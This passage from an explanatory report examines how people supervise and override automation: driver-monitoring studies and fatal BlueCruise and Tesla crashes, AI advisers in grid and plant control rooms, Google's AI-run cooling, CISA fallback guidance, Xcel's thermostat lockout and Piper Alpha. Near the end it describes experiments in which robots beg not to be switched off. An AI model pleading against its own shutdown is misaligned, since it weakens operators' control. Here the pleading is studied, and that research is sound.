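| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Escalated warnings fell, which a manufacturer could present as a success, but around the reminders drivers also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things than they had in the first week. Once a reminder had ended, they took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned the system's timing and found "windows of opportunity" between warnings. IIHS president David Harkey blamed the way the car trains its driver, saying in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel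 will do just that.

The reminders also took drivers' eyes off the road, because drivers turned to the central screen to read the message. Drivers looked at the road 77 per cent of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder and 56 per cent of the time during it.

Fourteen people are too few to represent Tesla owners, and one of them had 12 of the 16 lockouts. The volunteers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car, so Autopilot may not explain all of the change. Mueller and colleagues examined behaviour only around the reminders, and about a third of those clips had no usable data on where the driver was looking.

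*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in a larger group, 29 drivers who each borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The drivers ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the Pilot Assist system on than when driving unaided. They were grouped by which of three software versions their car had. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, and the third was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time throughout.

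Drivers choose when to switch on partial automation, and some may do so because they want to eat. The comparison with unaided driving may therefore overstate how much distraction the automation causes. This choice can't as easily explain why drivers grew more distracted over time. An earlier Volvo study, described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, found that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start.

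Design and advertising probably affect how much drivers disengage. Owners of General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot were more likely than owners of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist to take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, according to a survey in IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*. Advertisements for Super Cruise had shown drivers clapping along to a song. However, people who like to let go of the wheel may have bought the cars that allow it.

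### Steering-wheel sensors and cameras

Carmakers use driver monitoring to keep people attentive. Each type of sensor measures something that usually goes with attention, because no sensor on the market can detect what a driver is thinking.

| Sensor | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Torque sensor in the steering column or wheel | Small turning movements | A driver who nudges the wheel without looking up |
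| Touch sensor in the wheel | Contact with a hand | A driver who holds the wheel while reading |
| Camera facing the driver | Direction of the head or eyes | A driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else |

Torque sensors can miss a hand on the wheel and can mistake a knee for one. In the Tesla study, about half of the first-stage reminders began when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. Of the nine lockouts in which researchers could see the driver's hands, eight began with a hand on the wheel. Drivers also ended reminders with a knee 126 times.

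A camera can track where a driver is looking, which matters more because a driver has to see a hazard before responding to it. But drivers adapt to cameras too. In MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026), Pnina Gershon, who worked on both the Volvo and Tesla studies, describes "check behaviors", in which a driver glances up just long enough to avoid an alert. Large central screens also make gaze harder to interpret, since a driver looking at one might be checking the speed or choosing music.

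IIHS tests whether driver monitoring systems respond to obvious problems. Its engineers cover the camera, hide the driver's face, have the driver look down, or put a phone-sized foam block in the driver's hands. None of the 14 systems rated in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* met all the driver monitoring requirements, though Ford's came very close.

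Escalating warnings and lockouts make monitoring somewhat more effective. In the Tesla study, lockouts became rarer over the month, and the driver who had 12 began responding faster. But three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on within about five minutes, so they may not have understood the penalty. Owners seem willing to accept stricter systems. Fleet Management Weekly reported that most owners who had received reminders found them helpful, and that most people surveyed agreed lockouts would make them feel safer once they knew what lockouts were for.

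These warnings may make a driver more attentive over a whole trip, but they come too slowly to save one who looks away just before an obstacle appears. An escalated sequence in the Tesla study lasted 18 seconds on average, and a car at 120 km/h covers 600 metres in that time. Mueller and colleagues suggest escalating the warnings earlier and faster for drivers who repeatedly stop paying attention, although nobody has yet shown that this would work.

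Carmakers could also keep drivers busy instead of testing whether they are awake. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while Autopilot and Super Cruise stop steering until the driver switches them back on. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, based on a survey of 1,260 owners, supports the first approach. A bolder design would have the person drive and the car take control only when a camera detects that the driver has looked away. This would keep the person in practice.

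### The BlueCruise crashes

In 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with camera-based driver monitoring hit stationary vehicles in separate fatal crashes. Both cars were travelling at night at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) while BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, steered. Neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away, according to *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026).

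In San Antonio, Texas, the driver of a Ford using BlueCruise was probably looking at the navigation system when the car hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford had issued two alerts to watch the road 30 seconds before the crash, according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*. BlueCruise did not detect the Honda, and the Ford's separate emergency braking system didn't respond to it.

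Eight days later in Philadelphia, a driver who was drunk and using a phone hit a stationary car at 72 mph in roadworks with a 45 mph limit, killing two people. Her recklessness is enough to explain the crash, without assuming that she had learned to trust the system. But BlueCruise kept driving for her at 27 mph over the limit, and its monitoring system did not stop her.

The NTSB concluded in March 2026 that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. It also criticised Ford's monitoring system for missing glances away from the road. A system can therefore come close to passing IIHS's tests, which use a covered camera or a lowered head, and still miss the distraction that precedes a crash. Ford replied that the NTSB had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That is compatible with the NTSB's findings, because a system can work as intended and still depend on more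 attention than drivers give it.

### Tesla's recall and the open investigations

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars in the United States. A software-only update made visual alerts more prominent and simplified switching the steering feature on and off. It also added checks on drivers' attention, particularly away from motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed them.

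In April 2024 NHTSA closed the original case and opened another to examine whether the remedy was adequate, because cars with the update had also crashed. The regulator noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, which also handles city streets. In October 2024 it opened an investigation after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another, covering 2.88 million cars, into reports that the system had run red lights and changed lanes into oncoming traffic. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) gives a total of 58 reports at that point, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries.

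In the poor-visibility case, NHTSA is examining whether the cars detect when glare or dust has degraded their cameras, and whether they warn the driver in time. After nine crashes, one of them fatal, it upgraded the case in March 2026 to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. An engineering analysis is usually the last stage before NHTSA decides whether to seek a recall, and this one was still open in October.

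In September 2026 the US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi urged the government to act after NBC News found dozens of videos of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas. According to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, he also objected to a message telling drivers to stay focused while using Full Self-Driving, which some cars display when they detect drowsiness. A tired driver could read the message as advice to turn the system on.

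On 13 October a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

They have good reason to check the car's data first. In another fatal crash, the driver's intervention was the problem. A Tesla Model 3 ran into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden the automation, according to *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026). Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

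### Could supervised automation still prevent crashes?

Crash investigations cover only cases in which both the driver and the automation failed. They leave out the times when the car braked for something the driver had missed. A computer doesn't get tired or look at a phone, so an automated car with an inattentive supervisor could still be safer than the same person driving without automation.

Suppose that a person driving by hand fails to avoid one hazard in 10,000, and that the automation misses one in 500. If the supervising driver fails to catch a share *m* of the automation's misses, the two together fail at a rate of *m*/500. That is better than manual driving only if

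m / 500 < 1 / 10,000, which gives m < 5%

The driver would have to catch more than 95 per cent of the automation's mistakes. If the automation improved tenfold and missed one hazard in 5,000, catching half of its mistakes would be enough. Better automation can therefore make driving safer even as people pay less attention, if it improves faster than their attention declines. On the test track, 28 per cent of drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle. If drivers missed the same share of failures, the automation would have to miss fewer than one hazard in 2,800.

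Nobody knows the real values, and mileage alone doesn't reveal them. Ford says BlueCruise has covered a billion hands-free miles in five years (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). If the three people killed in San Antonio and Philadelphia were the only deaths, the rate would be 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with roughly 1.2 on all US roads. But BlueCruise works hands-free only in fairly new cars and on selected highways, which are safer than other roads. Other deaths may also have gone uncounted, since the NTSB points out that no federal rule requires these systems to record crash data.

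A fair test would compare cars of the same model and age, with the same emergency braking, driven by similar people on the same roads at similar times. Ideally, a carmaker would enable the feature for a random half of willing buyers and count every crash in both groups, whether or not the system was on at impact. Otherwise, a crash a second after the driver grabs the wheel could count as manual driving. Deaths are too rare to give a quick answer, so the comparison would have to begin with insurance claims and police reports.

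Existing comparisons of crashes with and without partial automation are limited. *IIHS Study Says Partial Automation May Not Prevent Crashes* reports that IIHS and the affiliated Highway Loss Data Institute studied crash data on Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, and doubted the benefits of partial automation. Those cars are old enough that the result may not apply to current systems. People who pay extra for automation may also drive differently from those who don't. Researchers can check for that by looking at roads where the feature doesn't work. If its owners have fewer crashes there too, something other than the automation is probably responsible.

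## How do people respond to automation in power grids, plants and buildings?

Control-room engineers usually have more time to decide than drivers do, but one decision can involve hundreds of readings, several colleagues and equipment in another town.

Suppose three parallel power lines each carry 70 megawatts (MW) and can safely carry 100. If a storm brings one down, automatic switches isolate it within a fraction of a second, and the other two then carry 105 MW each. A small overload heats the lines gradually, so the engineer on duty may have a few minutes to reroute power or tell a power station to produce less. If nobody acts, a second line will switch off automatically to prevent damage. The third will then carry all 210 MW and fail almost at once, and the blackout may spread.

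Engineers call this kind of overload "congestion", and they try to predict and remove it hours in advance. They work in groups, follow agreed procedures and sometimes telephone instructions to staff at a substation. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues warned that the shift to cleaner energy was making this work harder because it brought more information, more uncertainty and more software to watch.

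On a railway with more than 10,000 journeys a day, a minor disruption can upset the whole network, and dispatchers have little time to react, according to *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026).

### Advice and commands

Control-room software can recommend actions for people to carry out, or it can send commands straight to the equipment. A bad recommendation does harm only if someone accepts it, whereas a bad command takes effect unless someone steps in. This difference can be small in practice, because an operator who approves every recommendation without checking delays the software's errors but doesn't catch them.

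AI4REALNET is a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report up to September 2025, describes three levels of control: full human control, a middle level at which people and AI learn from each other, and full AI control. By then the researchers had built simulators and chosen 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios. The project has also released AINETUS, a free assistant for grid operators, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. LF Energy explains that AINETUS recommends ways to relieve congestion, either by rerouting power or by changing what power stations produce.

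### What operators do with recommendations

TenneT, a Dutch grid company, was one of the first to put an AI advisory tool into a working control room. The tool, GridOptions, looks up to 24 hours ahead for congestion and proposes several ways to relieve it, with evidence for and against each. The operator makes every decision and carries it out. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) argue in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* that operators are less likely to rely too much or too little on a tool that offers several options than on one that gives a single answer to accept or reject.

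Viebahn's team, with funding from AI4REALNET, tested the tool with all eight senior operators who use it. Everyone completed 11 small tasks, half of them without any help. They averaged 69 out of 100 on a questionnaire about trust in AI tools. Three of them then used the tool more freely and gave it 92 out of 100 for ease of use and zero for workload. The researchers had picked two of these three because they did so well on the first tasks, and a workload of zero suggests the exercise was much easier than a busy shift.

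The operators never faced a poor recommendation, so the study can't show whether they would catch one. Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing this next. Even if all eight operators rejected a bad recommendation, as many as 31 per cent of similar operators could still fail to catch it.

Some operators skipped the last step, a diagram of exactly which switches to move, because they already knew. Skipping it saves time when they remember correctly, but removes a check on their memory.

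#### A simulated chemical plant

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 87 people, mostly chemical-engineering students, handled three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. A second group had alarms sorted by importance, a third also had procedures on screen, and a fourth also had an AI adviser. The adviser detected faults early, explained their possible consequences and listed the steps to recover. Each group had one more aid than the last, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each aid.

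| Simulated fault | Effect of sorting the alarms | Effect of adding AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pressure control fails | Fewer alarms | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | No clear difference | Faster reaction and recovery, more accurate settings, fewer alarms |
| Reactor begins to overheat, with a flood of alarms | Fewer failures | No clear improvement |

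Moving the procedures on to a screen made little difference, apart from a faster response to the first fault.

The AI adviser's advantage in the first two faults came partly from alerting people earlier. The researchers timed everyone from the moment the fault began, and the adviser could point out the fault before an alarm sounded. Early notice is valuable in a real plant too, but these results don't show that the advice made people better at diagnosing faults.

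The third fault was an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, the time a colleague outside supposedly needed to fix the cooling. AI advice had no measurable benefit, but with only 21 people in each of the two groups, the study could have missed a modest one.

Sorting the alarms seems to have helped in the flood, but the lower failure rate is weak evidence by itself. A difference that large would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time, and the researchers made 31 comparisons between those two groups. People with sorted alarms also kept the temperature under control for longer, which is harder to attribute to chance. A plant with limited money might therefore do better to fix its alarms before buying an AI adviser.

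#### Testing whether people reject bad advice

An operator who accepts 90 per cent of an AI's recommendations might be rejecting exactly the tenth that are wrong, or a tenth at random. To tell which, experimenters have to mix good and bad recommendations and count separately how often operators reject good ones and accept bad ones. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an earlier study with the formaldehyde simulator, in which participants who agreed with the AI had to acknowledge its suggestion before following it. A record of those acknowledgements would help in counting both kinds of mistake if some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

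Such a test also needs participants like the people who would use the system. Many experiments on reliance use members of the public or paid online workers, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, warns that this limits what the experiments show about those users. An experienced grid operator may spot an error that a student would miss, but may also have stopped looking for errors after two years of good recommendations.

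### Google's data-centre cooling

Operators don't always want to approve every action. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built software that recommended settings for the fans and other cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Managers decided whether to use the recommendations, and the cooling systems used about 40 per cent less energy as a result, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). In August 2018 *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that the AI now controlled the cooling directly. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* reported that Google made the change after feedback from the staff who managed the data centres day to day.

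Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how much energy different combinations of settings would use. It then picked the one predicted to use the least energy within a set of safety constraints, according to Cooling Post. The software discarded any action it had low confidence in. It checked the rest against the constraints, and the data centre's own control system checked them again before carrying them out, 9to5Google reported.

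Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the limits as the technology matured. DataCenterNews Asia's *Google reveals AI system taking charge its data centres* reported an average saving of about 30 per cent after several months. The 30 and 40 per cent figures may come from different sites, seasons and starting points, so they don't show that people did better when they had the final decision.

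Staff could switch off AI control at any time, and the local system would go back to its older rules. This was much easier than taking over a car, because nobody had to start adjusting fans by hand. But they still had to recognise when to do it. In winter, for example, the AI learned to make the cooling water colder than normal because this took little energy in cold weather. An operator who sees an unusual setting like this has to judge whether the AI has found a saving or misread a sensor.

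In recent European demonstrations of automatic train operation, railway staff generally valued its consistency and predictability. The trials exposed problems with workload, trust and operating procedures, according to Europe's Rail's *BP report from mainline capacity assessment including testing OC* (2026).

### Official advice on fallback

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a guide for companies that run infrastructure. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

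The agencies hold people ultimately responsible for physical safety. They say large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, almost certainly should not make safety decisions, because these models can produce plausible but false information. Companies can put an AI's recommendations through the same approval process as any other change to the plant. The agencies are more wary of AI that influences the controls directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They advise designing systems so that a person has to step in at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold.

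The guidance calls for every process that uses AI to have a way back to conventional automation or manual operation. Companies should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they switch, and include instructions for bypassing it in their emergency plans. They should also negotiate with suppliers for the ability to turn off AI features.

Like Bainbridge, CISA warns that staff may lose the skills they need to operate equipment manually. It recommends training them to check the AI against other evidence, including vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

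The guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't specify how often staff should practise without AI or how quickly they must be able to take over. A company could comply even if its manual procedure needs six trained people and only two work the night shift. Conventional automation is usually the safer fallback, as in Google's data centres, as long as someone maintains it.

### Why people override automation that works

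People often have a good reason to override or disable automation, even when it would be safer to leave it on. Some have stopped believing it after many false alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley called disuse. CISA lists alarm errors among the risks of AI because they distract operators and can shut down equipment for no reason. It tells companies to compare how many false alarms and real faults they expect.

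During an alarm flood, even accurate alarms can delay an operator's response to the most important one. If 30 alarms arrive within a minute and the operator needs 20 seconds to read and judge each, the whole list takes ten minutes. The important alarm could be anywhere on the list, so the operator would take about five minutes on average to get to it. Hiding 24 minor alarms would cut the whole list to two minutes, as long as the software hid the right ones. Without that help, the operator may silence every alarm to think, and miss the important one.

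Operators also override automation because of what they know about the site. An operator may know that a temperature sensor reads high whenever a nearby furnace door opens, and cancel the automatic response each time. This is correct unless something really is overheating while the door is open. If operators record why they overrode the system, the company can move the sensor so that they no longer need to.

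Production targets can also lead people to disable automation that protects them. Suppose a safety sensor wrongly stops a conveyor six times a shift, for ten minutes each time. Bypassing it gains the crew an hour of output per shift, while the accident it makes more likely may not happen for years. Managers who measure output and never check the sensors are rewarding the bypass, even if the safety manual forbids it. Fixing the false stops will probably do more to prevent bypassing than a rule against it.

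### Thermostats that the power company controls

In buildings, the most common reason people override automation may be that they are too hot or too cold. Some power companies pay households for permission to adjust their thermostats when electricity is scarce, which the industry calls demand response. This doesn't require machine learning, but it raises the same question of who should make the final decision.

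On a hot afternoon, air conditioning can push electricity demand close to the limit of supply. The power company then sends a signal over the internet to the thermostats of households that have joined its scheme. Each thermostat raises its target temperature by a few degrees, so the air conditioner runs less and the home slowly warms up. Afterwards the target goes back down, and many air conditioners run hard at the same time to cool the homes again.

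Residents who get uncomfortable during an ordinary event can usually set the temperature back. The event is therefore a soft limit, like Boeing's protections, and stays in effect only for people who don't mind it much.

#### The Colorado lockout

On 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy took control of thermostats away from about 22,000 households in Colorado. Colorado Politics' *Xcel Energy remotely adjusts thermostats during power emergency* (2022) reported that the company blamed high temperatures and an unexpected loss of generation, and said it had never done this in the six years of its AC Rewards scheme. KNSI's *22000 Colorado Xcel Energy customers lose control of thermostat* (2022) reported that a power plant had gone offline.

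Households in the scheme received a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year. Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022) reported that they could normally override Xcel's settings, but not in an "energy emergency". One resident found his thermostat stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C) when it was 90°F (32°C) outside. He told Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* that he was used to seeing such messages and overriding them. Others reported 88°F (31°C) indoors during the lockout, which lasted for hours.

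Xcel replied that the scheme was voluntary. But someone who has overridden every previous event has learned to expect the override to work, regardless of the terms. Other people in the home may never have seen the terms.

#### What overrides cost the grid

If 10,000 homes each cut their demand by 1 kilowatt, total demand falls by 10 megawatts. If a quarter of them override the cut, demand falls by only 7.5 megawatts, and the company would need 13,334 homes to reach 10. At Xcel's 2022 rates, the extra 3,334 homes would cost about $333,000 in sign-up credits, plus $83,000 a year.

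Grid operators can plan around overrides if they know how many to expect, but the number can change with the weather because neighbours all feel the same heat. Suppose 10,000 homes can each save 1 kW. If each household decided independently, with a one-in-four chance of overriding, the total saving would rarely differ from 7.5 MW by more than 0.1 MW. With shared weather, a tenth of them might override on a mild day and half on the worst day of the summer, which would leave only 5 MW when the grid needs it most. To guarantee 10 MW on that day, a company would need 20,000 homes.

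Locking the thermostats restores the full 10 MW saving, at least the first time, but some households will then leave the scheme. If more than a quarter of households leave, the next lockout will save less than 7.5 MW, and the company would have done better to let people override.

#### Who should decide how hot a home gets?

Residents have a strong claim to control their own homes. They know things the power company can't see, such as whether the house has a baby or someone whose illness makes heat dangerous. They also bear the discomfort, while the benefit goes mostly to other people.

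The grid operator needs a dependable response, because if too many people override, engineers may have to cut power to whole districts. Everyone there would lose air conditioning, lights and refrigerators, including people who never joined the scheme and were not paid. A few hours at 26°C is a small burden by comparison, at least for a healthy adult.

Power companies could respect both claims better by offering two kinds of membership, with a small payment for households that keep the override and a larger one for those that accept an emergency lock. The lock would need a maximum indoor temperature and a medical exemption that works immediately, since someone with heatstroke can't wait for a call centre. A company could also let everyone override but take back part of the year's payment from those who do. That would discourage people who are only slightly warm from overriding, but it would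 be harder on poorer households.

An even gentler approach is to ask customers to use less power. On a hot day in August three years after the lockout, Xcel Energy (2025) encouraged its Colorado customers to set their thermostats to 78 degrees or higher from 3 to 10 p.m. Such a request can reach every customer, including the great majority who have never joined a scheme, and leaves them all in control. But the grid operator can't tell how many have agreed until it sees whether demand falls.

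## What makes people hesitate to switch a machine off?

Someone with the off switch for a robot or an oil platform within reach can still have good reasons to wait. Switching off a machine that talks or moves like a living thing can feel unkind. The person may also get no benefit from stopping it, unlike a household that overrides its thermostat and soon feels cooler. Stopping costs money, and whoever does it may have to justify the decision to a manager.

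### Robots that ask to stay on

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play a code-breaking game for eight minutes with the iCat, a talking robot 38 centimetres tall. Participants had read that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. Switching it off meant turning a dial, which took a second or two. When an experimenter told participants over a walkie-talkie to turn the robot off, it began to beg, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

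All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds if it had played well and been polite, and 11.8 seconds if it had played badly and been pushy. Some talked back to it. WGBH's *No mercy for robots* (2013) describes a woman who told the robot she would switch it off and then didn't, although every participant eventually did. According to the paper, nobody pressed the participants to switch the robot off and they could have left it on, but Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* reports that a scientist forced them to do it.

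Only eight people met the clever, polite robot, and the time they took to switch it off varied so much that the true average could be anywhere from about 15 to 54 seconds. That time also included the robot's begging, so participants may have spent part of the delay just listening.

A plea can also persuade people to leave a robot on. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering its questions. Nao joked and talked about itself with some of them and was polite and businesslike with the rest. An experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked.

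For 43 of the participants, Nao responded to this announcement by pleading to stay on and saying it was scared that it would never get light again. Thirteen of them left it on, compared with only one of the 42 who heard no plea. With a sample this small, the share of similar people who would leave the robot on after hearing the plea could be from 19 to 45 per cent. Nao's style of conversation had no clear effect on whether people switched it off, but it did affect how long they hesitated before doing so.

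| Nao's style | Average hesitation after a plea | Average hesitation without a plea |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty | 6.2 s | 5.1 s |
| Businesslike | 14.4 s | 4.3 s |

These times run from the end of the plea, so they don't include listening to it. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the chatty robot to cause the longest delays. They suggest that people didn't expect a plea from a robot that had never mentioned feelings, and needed time to make sense of it. The times in that group varied widely, so a few very slow people may account for much of the average.

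The 14 people who left Nao on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been given a choice. Two wanted to see whether it would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the plea.

The three who mentioned a choice were being reasonable, since the experimenter had never told anyone to switch the robot off. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) removed this ambiguity by instructing 106 students to switch Nao off at the end of a task. Nao then asked them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark. Thirty-five students (33 per cent) did not switch it off, a share close to that in the earlier experiment.

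That figure includes students who only told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter assured anyone who held back that switching Nao off was safe and would not harm it, and they then apparently switched it off. There was no clear difference in how many held back between students who had supervised the robot during the task and those who had worked with it as equals. Students with more positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to leave it on.

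### From toy robots to industrial machines

The students had no strong reason to switch these robots off, because nothing bad could happen if the robots stayed on. A factory worker who sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague does have a strong reason to press the stop button, and none of these experiments tests what people do in that situation. The results therefore don't show that a third of crane or press operators would refuse to stop their machines. Manufacturers can also avoid the problem by not building machines that beg to stay on.

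A delay of a few seconds could still matter. In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, the plea added about 5.3 seconds on average among people who did switch the robot off. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers about 8 metres in that time. The long delays after businesslike interactions with the Nao are the most relevant to industry, where machines rarely make social conversation. An unexpected message at the moment of shutdown might slow an operator down even if it expressed no emotion.

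Some shutdown messages give operators a good reason to hesitate. For example, a robot holding a heavy part over someone's head should warn the operator if stopping will make it drop the part. Designers could limit shutdown messages to warnings about physical consequences like this one and keep the stop button working while the message plays.

People also react emotionally to machines that look nothing like a person or an animal. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes beside an industrial-style robot arm, then switch it off. For half the students, all the motors lost power at once and the arm collapsed, while for the others it slowly folded up before the power went off.

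Seventeen of the 20 students who saw the robot arm collapse described it in negative terms, such as "dying" or "lifeless". Only three of the 20 who saw it fold up reacted negatively, and most of the others said something like "going to sleep". The students also rated the arm that folded up as more likeable and more intelligent.

Oberlender and Erel measured people's interpretations of the shutdown after they had pressed the button, so the experiment doesn't show whether seeing the arm collapse would make anyone slower to press it next time. The arm also nodded and leaned towards the students' work as if it were interested, which few factory robots do. Large industrial arms usually have brakes that lock the joints when the power goes off, so they freeze instead of collapsing.

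### When is a stop worth its cost?

With most industrial machines, money is a more likely reason to hesitate than sympathy. Suppose that stopping a plant costs *S*, an accident costs *A*, and a stop would certainly prevent the accident. If *p* is the chance of an accident when the plant keeps running, stopping is worthwhile when

p × A > S, which gives p > S / A

If a stop costs $200,000 and an accident costs $50 million, the company should stop the plant whenever the chance of an accident is above 0.4 per cent. It should therefore stop the plant even if it is 99 per cent sure that nothing is wrong.

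The operator doesn't pay for the stop or the accident. But a needless stop might bring them an awkward meeting, a lost bonus or a reputation for panicking. If they expect that to hurt them a tenth as much as an accident would, they have a reason to stop only when the chance of an accident is above 10 per cent. When the chance is between 0.4 and 10 per cent, the company would be better off stopping, but the operator has a reason to carry on.

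Suppose the chance of an accident is 2 per cent and the same situation comes up 100 times. Stopping every time costs $20 million, while carrying on every time leads to about two accidents, which cost $100 million in total. But 98 of the 100 stops would be needless, so a manager who judges each stop by whether there was a fault will conclude that the operator is nearly always wrong.

To bring the operator's threshold down to 0.4 per cent, the company would have to make a needless stop 25 times less damaging to the operator. Telling staff that safety comes first probably won't do this if their bonuses still depend on output. Making stops cheaper may work better. If operators can pause one part of the plant for $5,000, the company's threshold falls to 0.01 per cent, and a short pause is also less likely to get anyone into trouble.

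The rule is simpler than most real decisions. If a stop would prevent only half of the accidents, the threshold doubles to 0.8 per cent, and if stopping is itself dangerous, that danger raises the threshold too. Operators also have to guess *p* from incomplete readings, and few people can tell a 0.4 per cent risk from a 4 per cent one.

### Piper Alpha

Two oil industry disasters show what can delay a shutdown when lives are at stake. People made the decisions in both, before companies used AI to control such installations.

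On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. According to AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history*, workers had restarted a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing from its pipework. Flammable liquid leaked out, formed a vapour cloud and ignited. The explosion broke oil lines on the platform. Pipelines from neighbouring platforms were still under pressure and fed the leaks.

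The crews of two of those platforms, Tartan and Claymore, kept pumping. They did not feel they had the authority to shut down production without an instruction from shore, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*.

| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22.00 | First explosion on Piper Alpha |
| 22.20 | Gas pipeline from Tartan bursts |
| 22.40 | Tartan begins to shut down its oil production |
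| 22.50 | Gas pipeline from the Frigg field bursts |
| 23.00 | Claymore begins to shut down its oil production |
| 23.20 | Gas pipeline from Claymore bursts |

The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* gives the times of the explosion and the bursts. At first, gas escaped from the Tartan pipeline at about 3 tonnes per second. The burst at 22.50 destroyed a rescue boat and killed two of its crew and the six men they had just pulled from the sea. The shutdown times are less certain because they come from an unsigned account on the blog moonmetrix.

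The difference between company and personal thresholds fits this case well. The fire did not threaten the crews on Tartan and Claymore, but they might have had to answer for lost production if they had shut down. Another possible explanation is that they did not know how serious the fire was. Moonmetrix reports that the first explosions cut communications with Piper Alpha.

Stopping the oil sooner would probably have helped, but nobody can say how many people it would have saved. A gas pipeline stays full and under pressure after the pumping stops, so the gas could still have escaped once the fire weakened the pipes.

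The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster blamed the training and safety procedures of Occidental Petroleum, which ran the platform. *Learning from the Piper Alpha accident* likewise traces most of the errors and questionable decisions to the organisation's structure, procedures and culture. If crews had learned to wait for orders from shore, replacing them with braver people would not have reliably fixed the problem.

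### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst from a well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. A study group attributed the disaster to a failure to follow good practices that already existed, and a speaker at a National Academies workshop gave the same cause for Piper Alpha.

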